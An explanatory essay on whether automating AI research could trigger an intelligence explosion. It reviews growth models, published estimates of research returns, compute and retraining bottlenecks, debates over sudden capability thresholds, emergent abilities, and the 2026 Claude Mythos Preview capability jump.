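The last column is the most realistic because AI labour needs chips to run on. In Tadepalli's model, the total can never exceed the sum of human and AI labour, so ten units of AI labour per human unit allow at most an elevenfold increase. Duplicated effort would further reduce the effect on actual progress. But the comparison also shows that the simple limit of twice the speed at 50% automation is not a safe upper bound, because it depends on σ. Tadepalli reports that estimates of substitution between computing power and research labour range from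 fixed proportions to easy substitution.

Economic models of AI usually assume that tasks are complements, with σ below 1. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones connect this to the economist William Baumol's observation that farming and manufacturing tend to shrink as a share of the economy as they become more productive, while services that are hard to improve take up more of it. Growth then depends on work that is essential but improves slowly.

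In their model, automating part of research once and then stopping does not permanently raise the growth rate. Research speeds up at first, but this uses up the easier ideas sooner, and growth falls back to its old rate. Society keeps the extra technology it gained in the meantime. If AI instead takes over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. When research requires tasks in fixed proportions, automating a tenth of the remaining tasks each year has the same effect as adding 11% a year to the research staff, so growth is higher but steady. Growth accelerates if better technology also speeds up automation.

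In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build that feedback into a model of the whole American economy. They set σ at 0.3, so the tasks that people still do are serious "weak links". When automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without acceleration.

In their other scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If AI can eventually do every task, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. As a rough check, Jones and Tonetti apply the simple formula above with an ε of 1.06, which reaches infinity in 22 to 23 years. Their full model takes about 40 years from its start in 2020. So even when returns increase this strongly, a starting pace of a few percent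 a year leaves decades of fairly ordinary growth.

The three versions also differ in whether people will always have to do some of the tasks. With historical automation rates, they look the same for 75 years, then growth explodes in one and fades in another. The figures are preliminary and concern the economy, not AI research, which is starting from a much faster pace. But they suggest that a long, gradual acceleration is little help in predicting how the process ends.

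These models are most likely to be wrong about the size of σ. When σ is exactly 1, no task is strictly essential in this sense, and Aghion and colleagues show that growth can then explode while people still do part of the work. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones takes seriously the opposite possibility, that the tasks left to people hold growth back. He points out that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He expects the large gains to be delayed until AI takes over the vast majority of such weak links.

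### Faster than exponential without turning vertical

Technology's growth rate can keep rising forever without the curve ever turning vertical, as Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. This happens if technology improves at a speed proportional to *A* × log *A*, because each doubling of *A* then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. The formula with *A*^(1+ε) leaves out this case. When ε is above zero, each doubling multiplies the growth rate, and the curve heads for a vertical. Ord thinks growth could follow *A* × log *A* if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of how many there are, because they benefit a little from each other's work.

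The table compares three kinds of growth that all start at one doubling a year. Two of them accelerate, and both start with the acceleration from the example with ε = 0.2.

| Years | No acceleration | *A* × log *A* | *A*^1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 times | 2.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 2 | 4.0 times | 4.9 times | 5.1 times |
| 3.6 | 12 times | 26 times | 32 times |
| 5 | 32 times | 150 times | 370 times |
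| 7.2 | 150 times | 5,400 times | vertical |

The two accelerating curves are almost indistinguishable for the first two years, and by the time they separate, both are far above steady growth. Whether a curve turns vertical depends on what it does at arbitrarily high levels of technology, so no measurement over a limited period can show whether it will. Ord still counts increasing returns over such a period as some, but not strong, evidence that an explosion is coming.

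The choice of scale also affects whether progress looks steady or exponential. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so when a program gains rating points steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Some scales can even reach infinity without a takeoff. If an AI improves until it makes no mistakes on a set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but it has only reached 100% reliability on those tasks.

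Ord's main result concerns the generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. Somebody has to design, train and test each improved system before it can help produce the next one, a delay that smooth formulas leave out. Ord proves that when progress comes in separate rounds like this, the curve turns vertical only if two conditions hold. The generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, and the gains from all the rounds must add up to infinity, although each gain may be smaller than the one before.

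A 1985 example by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. Suppose AIs doing chip research take two years to double the speed of computer chips. Because they run on those chips, they then work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The times add up to four years, by which point the chips would be infinitely fast.

Real rounds have a minimum length. If no round in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month, the first five doublings still take 46.5 months, but after that speed doubles once a month. This growth is exponential and never turns vertical, but it still multiplies speed by about 4,000 every year. People might therefore be unable to keep up even without a vertical curve.

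Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines may take decades, and improving the main stage of training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a fixed model in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes the system capable, so the gains would probably run out quickly.

On this basis, Ord describes one plausible course for an explosion, starting with exponential growth at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises. Once AI does all the work and the generation time can't fall any further, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, until the possible improvements run out and progress levels off. The period of rising growth rates starts from the human pace, as Christiano's boring picture requires, but its length depends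 on how quickly the generation time falls. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

AI progress could be dangerous even if the growth rate stopped climbing. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, each year would bring as much progress as a decade of human-driven research.

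## Does a threshold return once AI research is fully automated?

As long as people do part of the research, their share of the work limits how much AI can speed up the whole. Full automation would remove that limit. Better AI software would supply more research labour, which would produce still better software without further help from people. Whether progress then speeds up or dies down depends on whether the number *r* is above or below 1. This is the strongest formal challenge to the boring picture, because it seems to bring back the decisive threshold that Christiano rejected.

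Analyses of this loop usually hold computing hardware fixed, because new chip factories take years to build and a very rapid acceleration would probably have to start with software. "Software" means everything except the chips: training methods, model designs, data, and the programs that let a model use tools. A *software intelligence explosion* is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress on fixed hardware.

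### The condition for acceleration

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and *A* measures how efficiently it uses them. Doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the number of researchers in Jones's growth law is now proportional to *A*. The law becomes

Ȧ/*A* = *c* × *A*^(λ−β),

where Ȧ/*A* is the growth rate and the constant *c* includes the fixed amount of compute. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, and *r* is the ratio λ/β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.25 and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 7%. If β is 0.6 instead, *r* is 0.83 and each doubling lowers it by about 7%.

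*r* is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third 4.5, the doublings take two months, then six weeks, then about five weeks. If that pattern continues, the total time for all future doublings approaches eight months, and efficiency grows without limit as that date nears.

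The same example separates *r* from *k*, the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If each paper counts as an improvement and each doubling of efficiency as a generation, *k* is 3 in the case that fizzles and only 1.5 in the case that explodes. Both values are above 1, and neither process needs people to keep it going. The first slows down because each doubling needs so many more papers that it takes longer than the last. A *k* above 1 means improvements keep leading to more improvements, while an *r* above 1 means the growth rate keeps rising.

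AI progress would therefore continue even with an *r* below 1. Eth and Davidson consider an *r* of 0.7, with a first doubling that takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They very roughly put the recent growth of leading AI systems at 64-fold a year, including hardware growth. Even if progress eventually slowed, it could therefore first continue for about a year at something like today's pace.

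### Estimating *r* from human research

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI research is fully automated by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the years when people did the research. This works because, under Jones's law, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research staff when that rate is steady.

Eth and Davidson took most of their figures from a 2024 analysis by Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho for the research group Epoch AI. They added a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. On large problems, the typical family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which gives an *r* of 4. Ho and Parker Whitfill made further estimates in 2025, as did Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Tadepalli reports Davidson and Houlden's figure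 alongside his own. The ranges given for these estimates are not all of the same statistical kind.

| Estimate | What it measures | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | |
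| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Data needed for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 | |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 | |
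| Eth and Davidson | Algorithms in general | about 4 | |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1, and the highest values come from the fields least like modern AI. The estimate for language models is the most relevant, and its whole range is above 1. That is evidence for an explosion, though its strength depends on how well past progress predicts what would happen with a fixed supply of chips.

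The largest worry about the historical estimates is that compute grew rapidly throughout the period. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of the apparent software progress may have depended on this growth. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute and fairly small ones when it doesn't. Such discoveries might become rarer if the stock of chips were fixed, so the estimates may be too high.

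Other problems bias the estimates in the opposite direction or in no clear direction. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main stage of training. Most also measure the compute needed to train an AI, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the authors who published in a field, which may miss contributors from neighbouring fields. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of λ average 1.40 across three fields. Jones's law doesn't allow λ above 1, and a value that high suggests that the data cannot separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder ideas.

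Eth and Davidson used their judgement to adjust for some of this. They thought that improvements after training might double *r*, and that new abilities, which measures of efficiency miss, might double it again. Their best guess for *r* was 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60%, if hardware stayed fixed after full automation and nobody intervened. They also expected *r* to fall eventually, because there is a limit to what a given set of chips can do, but they saw no reason for this limit to lie just above human ability.

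In practice, hardware would not stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which can happen even if the feedback from software alone is too weak. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and automating 5% of tasks elsewhere makes the growth curve vertical within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not change the result if automation spreads fast enough.

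### Two conditions instead of one

Using a single *r* means treating better AI as equivalent to more AI. Tadepalli objects that enough quantity could then make up for any lack of quality. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

He separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work AI gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster and research waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. The slower of the two eventually sets the pace, so an explosion requires both of these ratios to be above 1:

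efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research staff

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research staff).

As before, σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. When σ is higher, the human-only share doesn't need to shrink as fast.

Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency growth. The one with half the weight tracks the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Better algorithms cut that compute by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The other three estimates concern training. Together, the four give a continuous growth rate of 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86, the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies, gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

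Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used the *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If an AI can do every task up to a certain length, its share of the work is the share of research hours spent on tasks of that length or shorter. He estimated how working hours divide between short and long tasks from 96 software and research tasks that skilled people had been timed completing. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still done by people.

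The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software. With compute fixed, the human-only share would then shrink at a continuous rate of about 1.16 a year. If σ is 0.61, it only has to shrink at about 0.34 a year, which gives capability returns of 3.45.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations that drew each input from a plausible range.

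| | Central value | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49% is the share of draws in which an explosion occurs, taken from distributions that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion, and he thinks data this noisy cannot support a precise probability. His firmer result is that efficiency is more likely to be the limit, since it has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

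The central value of 1.07 depends heavily on how the four efficiency estimates are weighted. The GPQA figure alone would give returns of about 1.4. One of the training estimates is only a 2.6-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, because it leaves out changes that help mainly at large scale, which by its accounting produced most of the efficiency gains. Used alone, it would give returns of about 0.1, far too low for an explosion. This raises the worry about fixed chips again, and better statistics on the same data won't settle it.

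The capability figure looks safer, but the central estimate of how much long work remains comes from only 15 of the 96 tasks, the ones that took people longer than four hours. Capability returns would still be about 1.4 with Tadepalli's lowest value for the share of remaining work that each doubling automates. They fall below 1 if σ is also zero, meaning that no amount of work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another.

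Two omissions limit what the model can show about full automation. In its equations, people always do some share of the tasks, however small. If AI did everything, only the efficiency condition would remain, which is essentially Eth and Davidson's *r* applied to the cost of running AI. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, which may be the most serious obstacle.

### Compute for experiments

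AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. If experiments and labour have to grow together, millions of extra AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would mostly wait for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to study how well compute and research labour can replace each other, which is measured by σ. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and a heavy shift in spending towards compute would indicate that the two are good substitutes. If σ is above 1, they substitute well enough for the ordinary condition, *r* above 1, to apply. If σ is below 1, compute limits research however much labour there is, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves.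 Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible.

Their estimate of σ was 2.58 when they counted all research compute, which would allow an explosion. They then counted only the experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. The cost of these experiments had risen faster than wages, and the estimate of σ fell to about zero. In that version of the model, adding labour without running more large experiments does not speed up progress.

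Which version is right depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must, better algorithms don't help. They reduce the compute a given experiment needs, but they also make the largest models correspondingly more powerful, so the experiments that matter still take up the same share of the available chips.

Neither estimate is solid. Both rest on 27 data points, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption, which holds the number of large experiments constant, could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the cutoff of 1, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

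In the middle case, where σ is exactly 1, Whitfill and Wu's formula requires *r* to be larger than 1 divided by labour's share of the research effort. Tadepalli cites an estimate that compute takes about two thirds of research spending. That would leave a third for labour, so *r* would have to exceed 3. Few published central values of *r* are that high.

Eth and Davidson reply that AI researchers could learn more from smaller experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Plentiful AI labour could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and work on improvements that need little compute, such as better tools around an existing model.

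This reply answers the claim that research would stop at once, but a single improvement in extrapolating from small experiments isn't enough for an explosion. In Whitfill and Wu's model, being able to learn from experiments a thousandth of the size allows 1,000 times as many experiments, but this gain happens only once, and then the same limit returns. The loop can keep accelerating only if AI keeps getting better at extrapolation, so that the smallest useful experiment keeps shrinking relative to a full training run. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly bring such improvements, and call the evidence on compute mixed.

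### Retraining and teamwork

Even with enough compute, an AI has to be trained before it can do research, and the longest training runs now take three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that the curve of AI progress can't become vertical unless the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero.

Eth and Davidson propose using some of the efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could finish its next run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into eight months. If each takes 90% as long, the limit is 20 months. They therefore expect retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Davidson estimates from a simple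 model that retraining would make the period between full automation and superhuman AI one to three times as long.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that each training run can be shorter than the last while *r* stays above 1. Gains used to shorten runs can't be used for anything else, so an *r* of 1.07 leaves little to spare. Companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, for example by giving it better tools or brief extra training, though nobody knows how much improvement such methods can bring.

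Another objection is that a very large workforce may not be able to do all its work at the same time. In Jones's law, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements one after another.

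Better tools and ways of organising the work raise the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell argues that an *r* above 1 leads to the usual explosion only if these improve at least as fast as the workforce grows. If they lag somewhat behind, the explosion is slower, and if they lag far enough behind, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't keep it rising. An *r* above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion, though an *r* below 1 still rules one out on fixed inputs. Copies of an AI start with the same knowledge and can share their notes instantly, so switching from human to AI researchers might raise the limit a great deal, but only once. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied how fast it rises after that.

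### How sharp is the threshold?

Progress keeps accelerating if *r* stays above 1 and none of these obstacles stops the loop, and it gradually slows if *r* is below 1. In that sense, *r* = 1 is a threshold, and it matters a great deal in the long run. But it would act like a critical mass only if crossing it also changed the pace abruptly.

Under the growth law, if no effort is duplicated (λ = 1), the pace doubles after *r*/(*r* − 1) doublings of software when *r* is above 1, and halves after *r*/(1 − *r*) doublings when *r* is below 1.

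| *r* | Change in pace | Improvement in software before it happens | Time needed, if the first doubling takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Halves | 5-fold | 3 months |
| 0.9 | Halves | 500-fold | 12 months |
| 1 | None | | |
| 1.1 | Doubles | 2,000-fold | 8 months |
| 1.5 | Doubles | 8-fold | 10 weeks |
| 3 | Doubles | 2.8-fold | 6 weeks |

When *r* is near 1, the pace of progress changes very little at first. Software doubles between 11 and 12 times in the first year with an *r* of 0.99, and between 12 and 13 times with an *r* of 1.01. At Tadepalli's central value of 1.07, software has to improve about 40,000-fold before the pace doubles. Duplicated effort would make the change even more gradual. In the Chicago pile, by contrast, a rise in *k* of less than 1% could have made the reaction thousands of times as fast.

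The acceleration is steep when *r* is well above 1, and several of the published ranges include such values. But those estimates describe the years when people did the research. If they are right, *r* was already above 1 then, and automation changes the source of the labour from people to software. *r* will have to fall as software approaches the limits of the hardware, so it is more likely to drop below 1, which would end an explosion, than to rise above it.

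Fully automating AI research could still cause a jump if it happened all at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if AI with expert research ability needed no more computing power than present systems. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might have to think for so long that 10 million of them would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. They also expect much of the increase to come before full automation, as people concentrate on the few tasks not yet automated.

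The loop can also become self-sustaining before automation is complete. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition that covers partial automation. A 1% gain in software efficiency may make later ideas harder or easier to find, and it also provides more capable AI to help with the research. If these two effects together raise the speed of further gains by more than 1%, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or hardware.

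For AI progress to hold a steady pace with fixed staff and hardware, research productivity would have to rise by an estimated 15% for each point that AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Above that, progress would speed up. Since AI coding agents appeared, the rise has been roughly 9% per point, and it has been growing. If it continues to grow gradually, it will pass 15% without any jump in the pace of research. Companies would probably not notice, because their growing staff and hardware would be speeding up progress anyway.

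Christiano's claim that takeoff has no sudden start therefore still holds, provided that automation itself is gradual. But his forecasting method also needs an estimate of *r*. The pace of human-driven research, together with how much AI has already sped it up, gives the speed at which a fully automated loop would start, but two loops that start at the same speed could differ enormously within a year if one had an *r* of 0.7 and the other an *r* of 1.5.

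## Could AI progress still jump suddenly?

AI progress could jump even without self-improvement, because of a single new idea or a training run much larger than any before it. A forecast based on the earlier trend would then be wrong, even if Christiano is right that AI's contribution to research grows gradually.

Soares raised this possibility in his reply to the 2022 comment. His doubts about the boring picture had little to do with *k*. He expected AI to cross other thresholds, like the one between chimpanzees and people.

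### Chimpanzees and people

In Soares's account, natural selection improved brains in its usual slow way until human ancestors passed a point where a much faster process took over from it. That process was not people redesigning their own brains. He thinks ordinary AI training could lead to a similar shock. Self-improvement would probably make the shock larger, but it wouldn't have to be the cause.

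Yudkowsky and Soares develop the comparison in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts, and humans have no extra "engineering" module that explains why only they reached the moon. The main anatomical difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. They grew in small steps, but a huge gap in ability opened quickly by evolutionary standards. Nobody knows which change made the difference, so we can't tell how close current AI is to a similar point.

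Christiano answered an earlier version of this argument in 2018. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology, so they were much worse at both than animals with brains that size could have been. When selection began to favour these abilities, progress was fast because there were many easy improvements to make. AI developers select for useful abilities all the time, which should leave less room for a sudden gain.

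Hanson thought that the human advantage came largely from a one-time change, the ability to accumulate knowledge through culture. Early humans lacked that accumulated knowledge, but language models learn from it during training. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may therefore not act as thresholds for AI. They suggest that the missing capability might instead be better long-term memory or continuous learning.

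Increasing the size of language models hasn't, on its own, revealed an obvious threshold so far. By Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, the models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, equivalent to repeating the increase from chimpanzee to human brain size five or six times. The models became far more useful, but researchers could still fit fairly smooth trends to their progress. This is weak evidence against a threshold at larger sizes, because a model's parameter count is not closely equivalent to brain size.

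Another participant in the 2022 discussion argued that scientific ability comes in steps. Starting a new field is a change from nothing to something, and one discovery often leads to several others. The same human brain also turned out to be capable of astrophysics, biochemistry and economics, without evolving a separate ability for each, and these fields appeared within a few centuries of each other. An AI that became capable of real science in one field might therefore do so in every field at about the same time.

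That argument gives a good reason to expect breadth, but it doesn't show that progress will be fast. The first AI able to open a new field might do it rarely, at great expense and with much help. The general ability that people share also took a long time to produce modern science, because each generation had to build on the work of earlier ones.

### AlphaGo Zero

The standard example of a jump in AI is the board game Go. In about two years, programs went from posing no threat to professional players to being far better than them. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned entirely by playing against itself. Within three days of training, it surpassed the strategies that people had built up over centuries.

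Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's view that AI would need many components and a lot of human knowledge from across the economy. The system was simple, and a single company built it. It also showed that large gains don't require self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted the speed and would have lost money betting against it.

According to a participant in the 2022 discussion, Christiano replied that Go had not been a competitive industry. Few people stood to make money from a better Go program, so one well-funded team could advance the field a long way at once. Christiano's general argument, from the discussion of his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, is that when a goal is obviously valuable, many people work towards it by many different routes. He thinks most progress in such fields comes in small steps.

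New technologies don't necessarily break this pattern. Christiano pointed out that a new approach is usually worse than the old one at first and takes years of work to catch up. In a large field, people notice the new approach and invest heavily in it before it catches up. Observers can then follow a continuous curve for each approach and estimate when the two will cross, as they could with solar power, early cars and deep learning.

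One participant objected that a new idea can still change the trend. The first version may barely beat the existing technology, but progress is faster from then on, so extrapolating from earlier years gives the wrong forecast. Another replied that new ideas often just keep an old trend going, and gave the example of computer chips, where engineers have had to replace one technique with another to maintain the same exponential growth.

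It seems harder to answer the objection that companies might compete over a shallow kind of intelligence that sells well, while a deeper kind has little commercial value until it is nearly complete. Few people would then work on the deeper kind, and it could improve suddenly, as Go AI did, even in a crowded industry. Christiano's argument only applies to abilities that are worth paying for at every stage of development. AI research seems to meet this condition, because an AI that speeds up even a small part of the research is already valuable to AI companies.

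Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI doing research. A participant suggested that an AI familiar with neuroscience, chip design and the theory of neural networks could combine them to make AI a hundred times more efficient. Christiano expected people to develop such ideas gradually and get modest gains from them. He expected AI to speed up this work slightly before it eventually sped it up greatly. He thought a single innovation might cut the compute needed for an impressive result by a factor of 2, or perhaps 10, but not 100.

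### How often do technologies jump?

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts searched 37 technological trends for sudden jumps and published their results in 2020. They measured each jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. They found ten jumps that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress.

The first nuclear weapons were a sudden jump in technological progress. So was the 1987 discovery of a material that conducted electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than any known before. Other jumps came mainly from a decision to build something very large. The steamship *Great Eastern* was far bigger than earlier ships, and the George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the longest span in the world.

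About a third of the trends contained at least one jump of this size. That share probably overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers chose many of the trends after somebody suggested they contained one. The trends also covered long periods, so a jump in any particular year was very unlikely. The survey supports Christiano's claim that most progress is gradual, but a confident forecast of gradual progress in a single technology would sometimes have been badly wrong.

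The AI Impacts survey found no jump worth ten years of progress in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth about four years. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that started the deep learning boom, didn't produce a ten-year jump on the survey's measures either. A four-year jump would still matter a great deal if takeoff lasted only a few years, so the survey's ten-year cutoff is too high to rule out every jump that could upset a forecast.

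### Do abilities emerge abruptly?

In the 2022 discussion, the participant who disagreed with Christiano about combining fields also argued that a language model's average error at predicting text falls smoothly as the model grows, but particular skills can appear suddenly. One model might produce no useful research ideas, and its successor might produce five.

That same year, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google and elsewhere collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In tests such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

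Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and only a completely correct answer counts. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves about one problem in a thousand. At 80% it solves 11% of problems, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. The model improves steadily at individual steps, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave partial credit, the jumps in arithmetic largely disappeared.

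This explains many of the sharp curves, but the change in practical ability is still real. A program with one fatal bug doesn't run, however good the rest of it is. A gradual measure helps forecasters only if they know beforehand which measure to follow and what level it must reach before the ability is useful.

Later work complicated both positions. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their average error at predicting text instead of by their size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their error fell below a certain point, even when the scoring gave partial credit. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same small models many times from different random starting points. The share of runs that learned a skill rose smoothly with model size, although an individual run could still look like a sudden breakthrough.

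So forecasts of average performance are more reliable than forecasts of when a particular skill will appear. This supports the boring picture if AI research depends on many skills that improve at different times, but much less if one last missing skill is holding research back. The problem of choosing a measure came up again in 2026, when Anthropic released a model whose apparent jump depended partly on which index people used.

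### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and reported the model's abilities and risks in a document called a system card. Anthropic tracked progress across models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its models' scores had followed a fairly steady line for years, and Mythos Preview scored well above that line.

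Anthropic fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on which model marked the break. A single jump can produce a range like this, so it isn't strong evidence of acceleration. On a trend of 14 points a year, a jump of six points makes progress look 3.6 times as fast when measured over two months and 1.9 times as fast when measured over six.

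Later in April, Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the previous trend line, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year. That gap equals roughly five months of progress at the earlier pace. The estimate is uncertain because few tests were hard enough for the model, and a different choice of tests would have changed its score.

The jump may disappear on the public version of the index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reports that outside estimates converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale, which also covers OpenAI and Google models, and found Mythos Preview about on trend. Anthropic had been behind on that scale, so part of the jump may have been Anthropic catching up with the other companies.

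In cybersecurity, Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of the whole field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploiting software weaknesses, and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch found less evidence of a jump in the ability to find weaknesses. Reports of serious weaknesses rose sharply after the release, but companies were also spending far more on looking for them, and earlier models were already good at finding them.

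#### What caused the jump?

Todd considers four explanations. The result could be (1) a fluke or catching up, (2) the product of an unusually large training run by Anthropic, (3) a sign that AI had learned general skills for working independently, or (4) a sign that AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. He finds the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company can't keep enlarging its models that quickly, so such a jump would bring future progress forward without making later progress faster.

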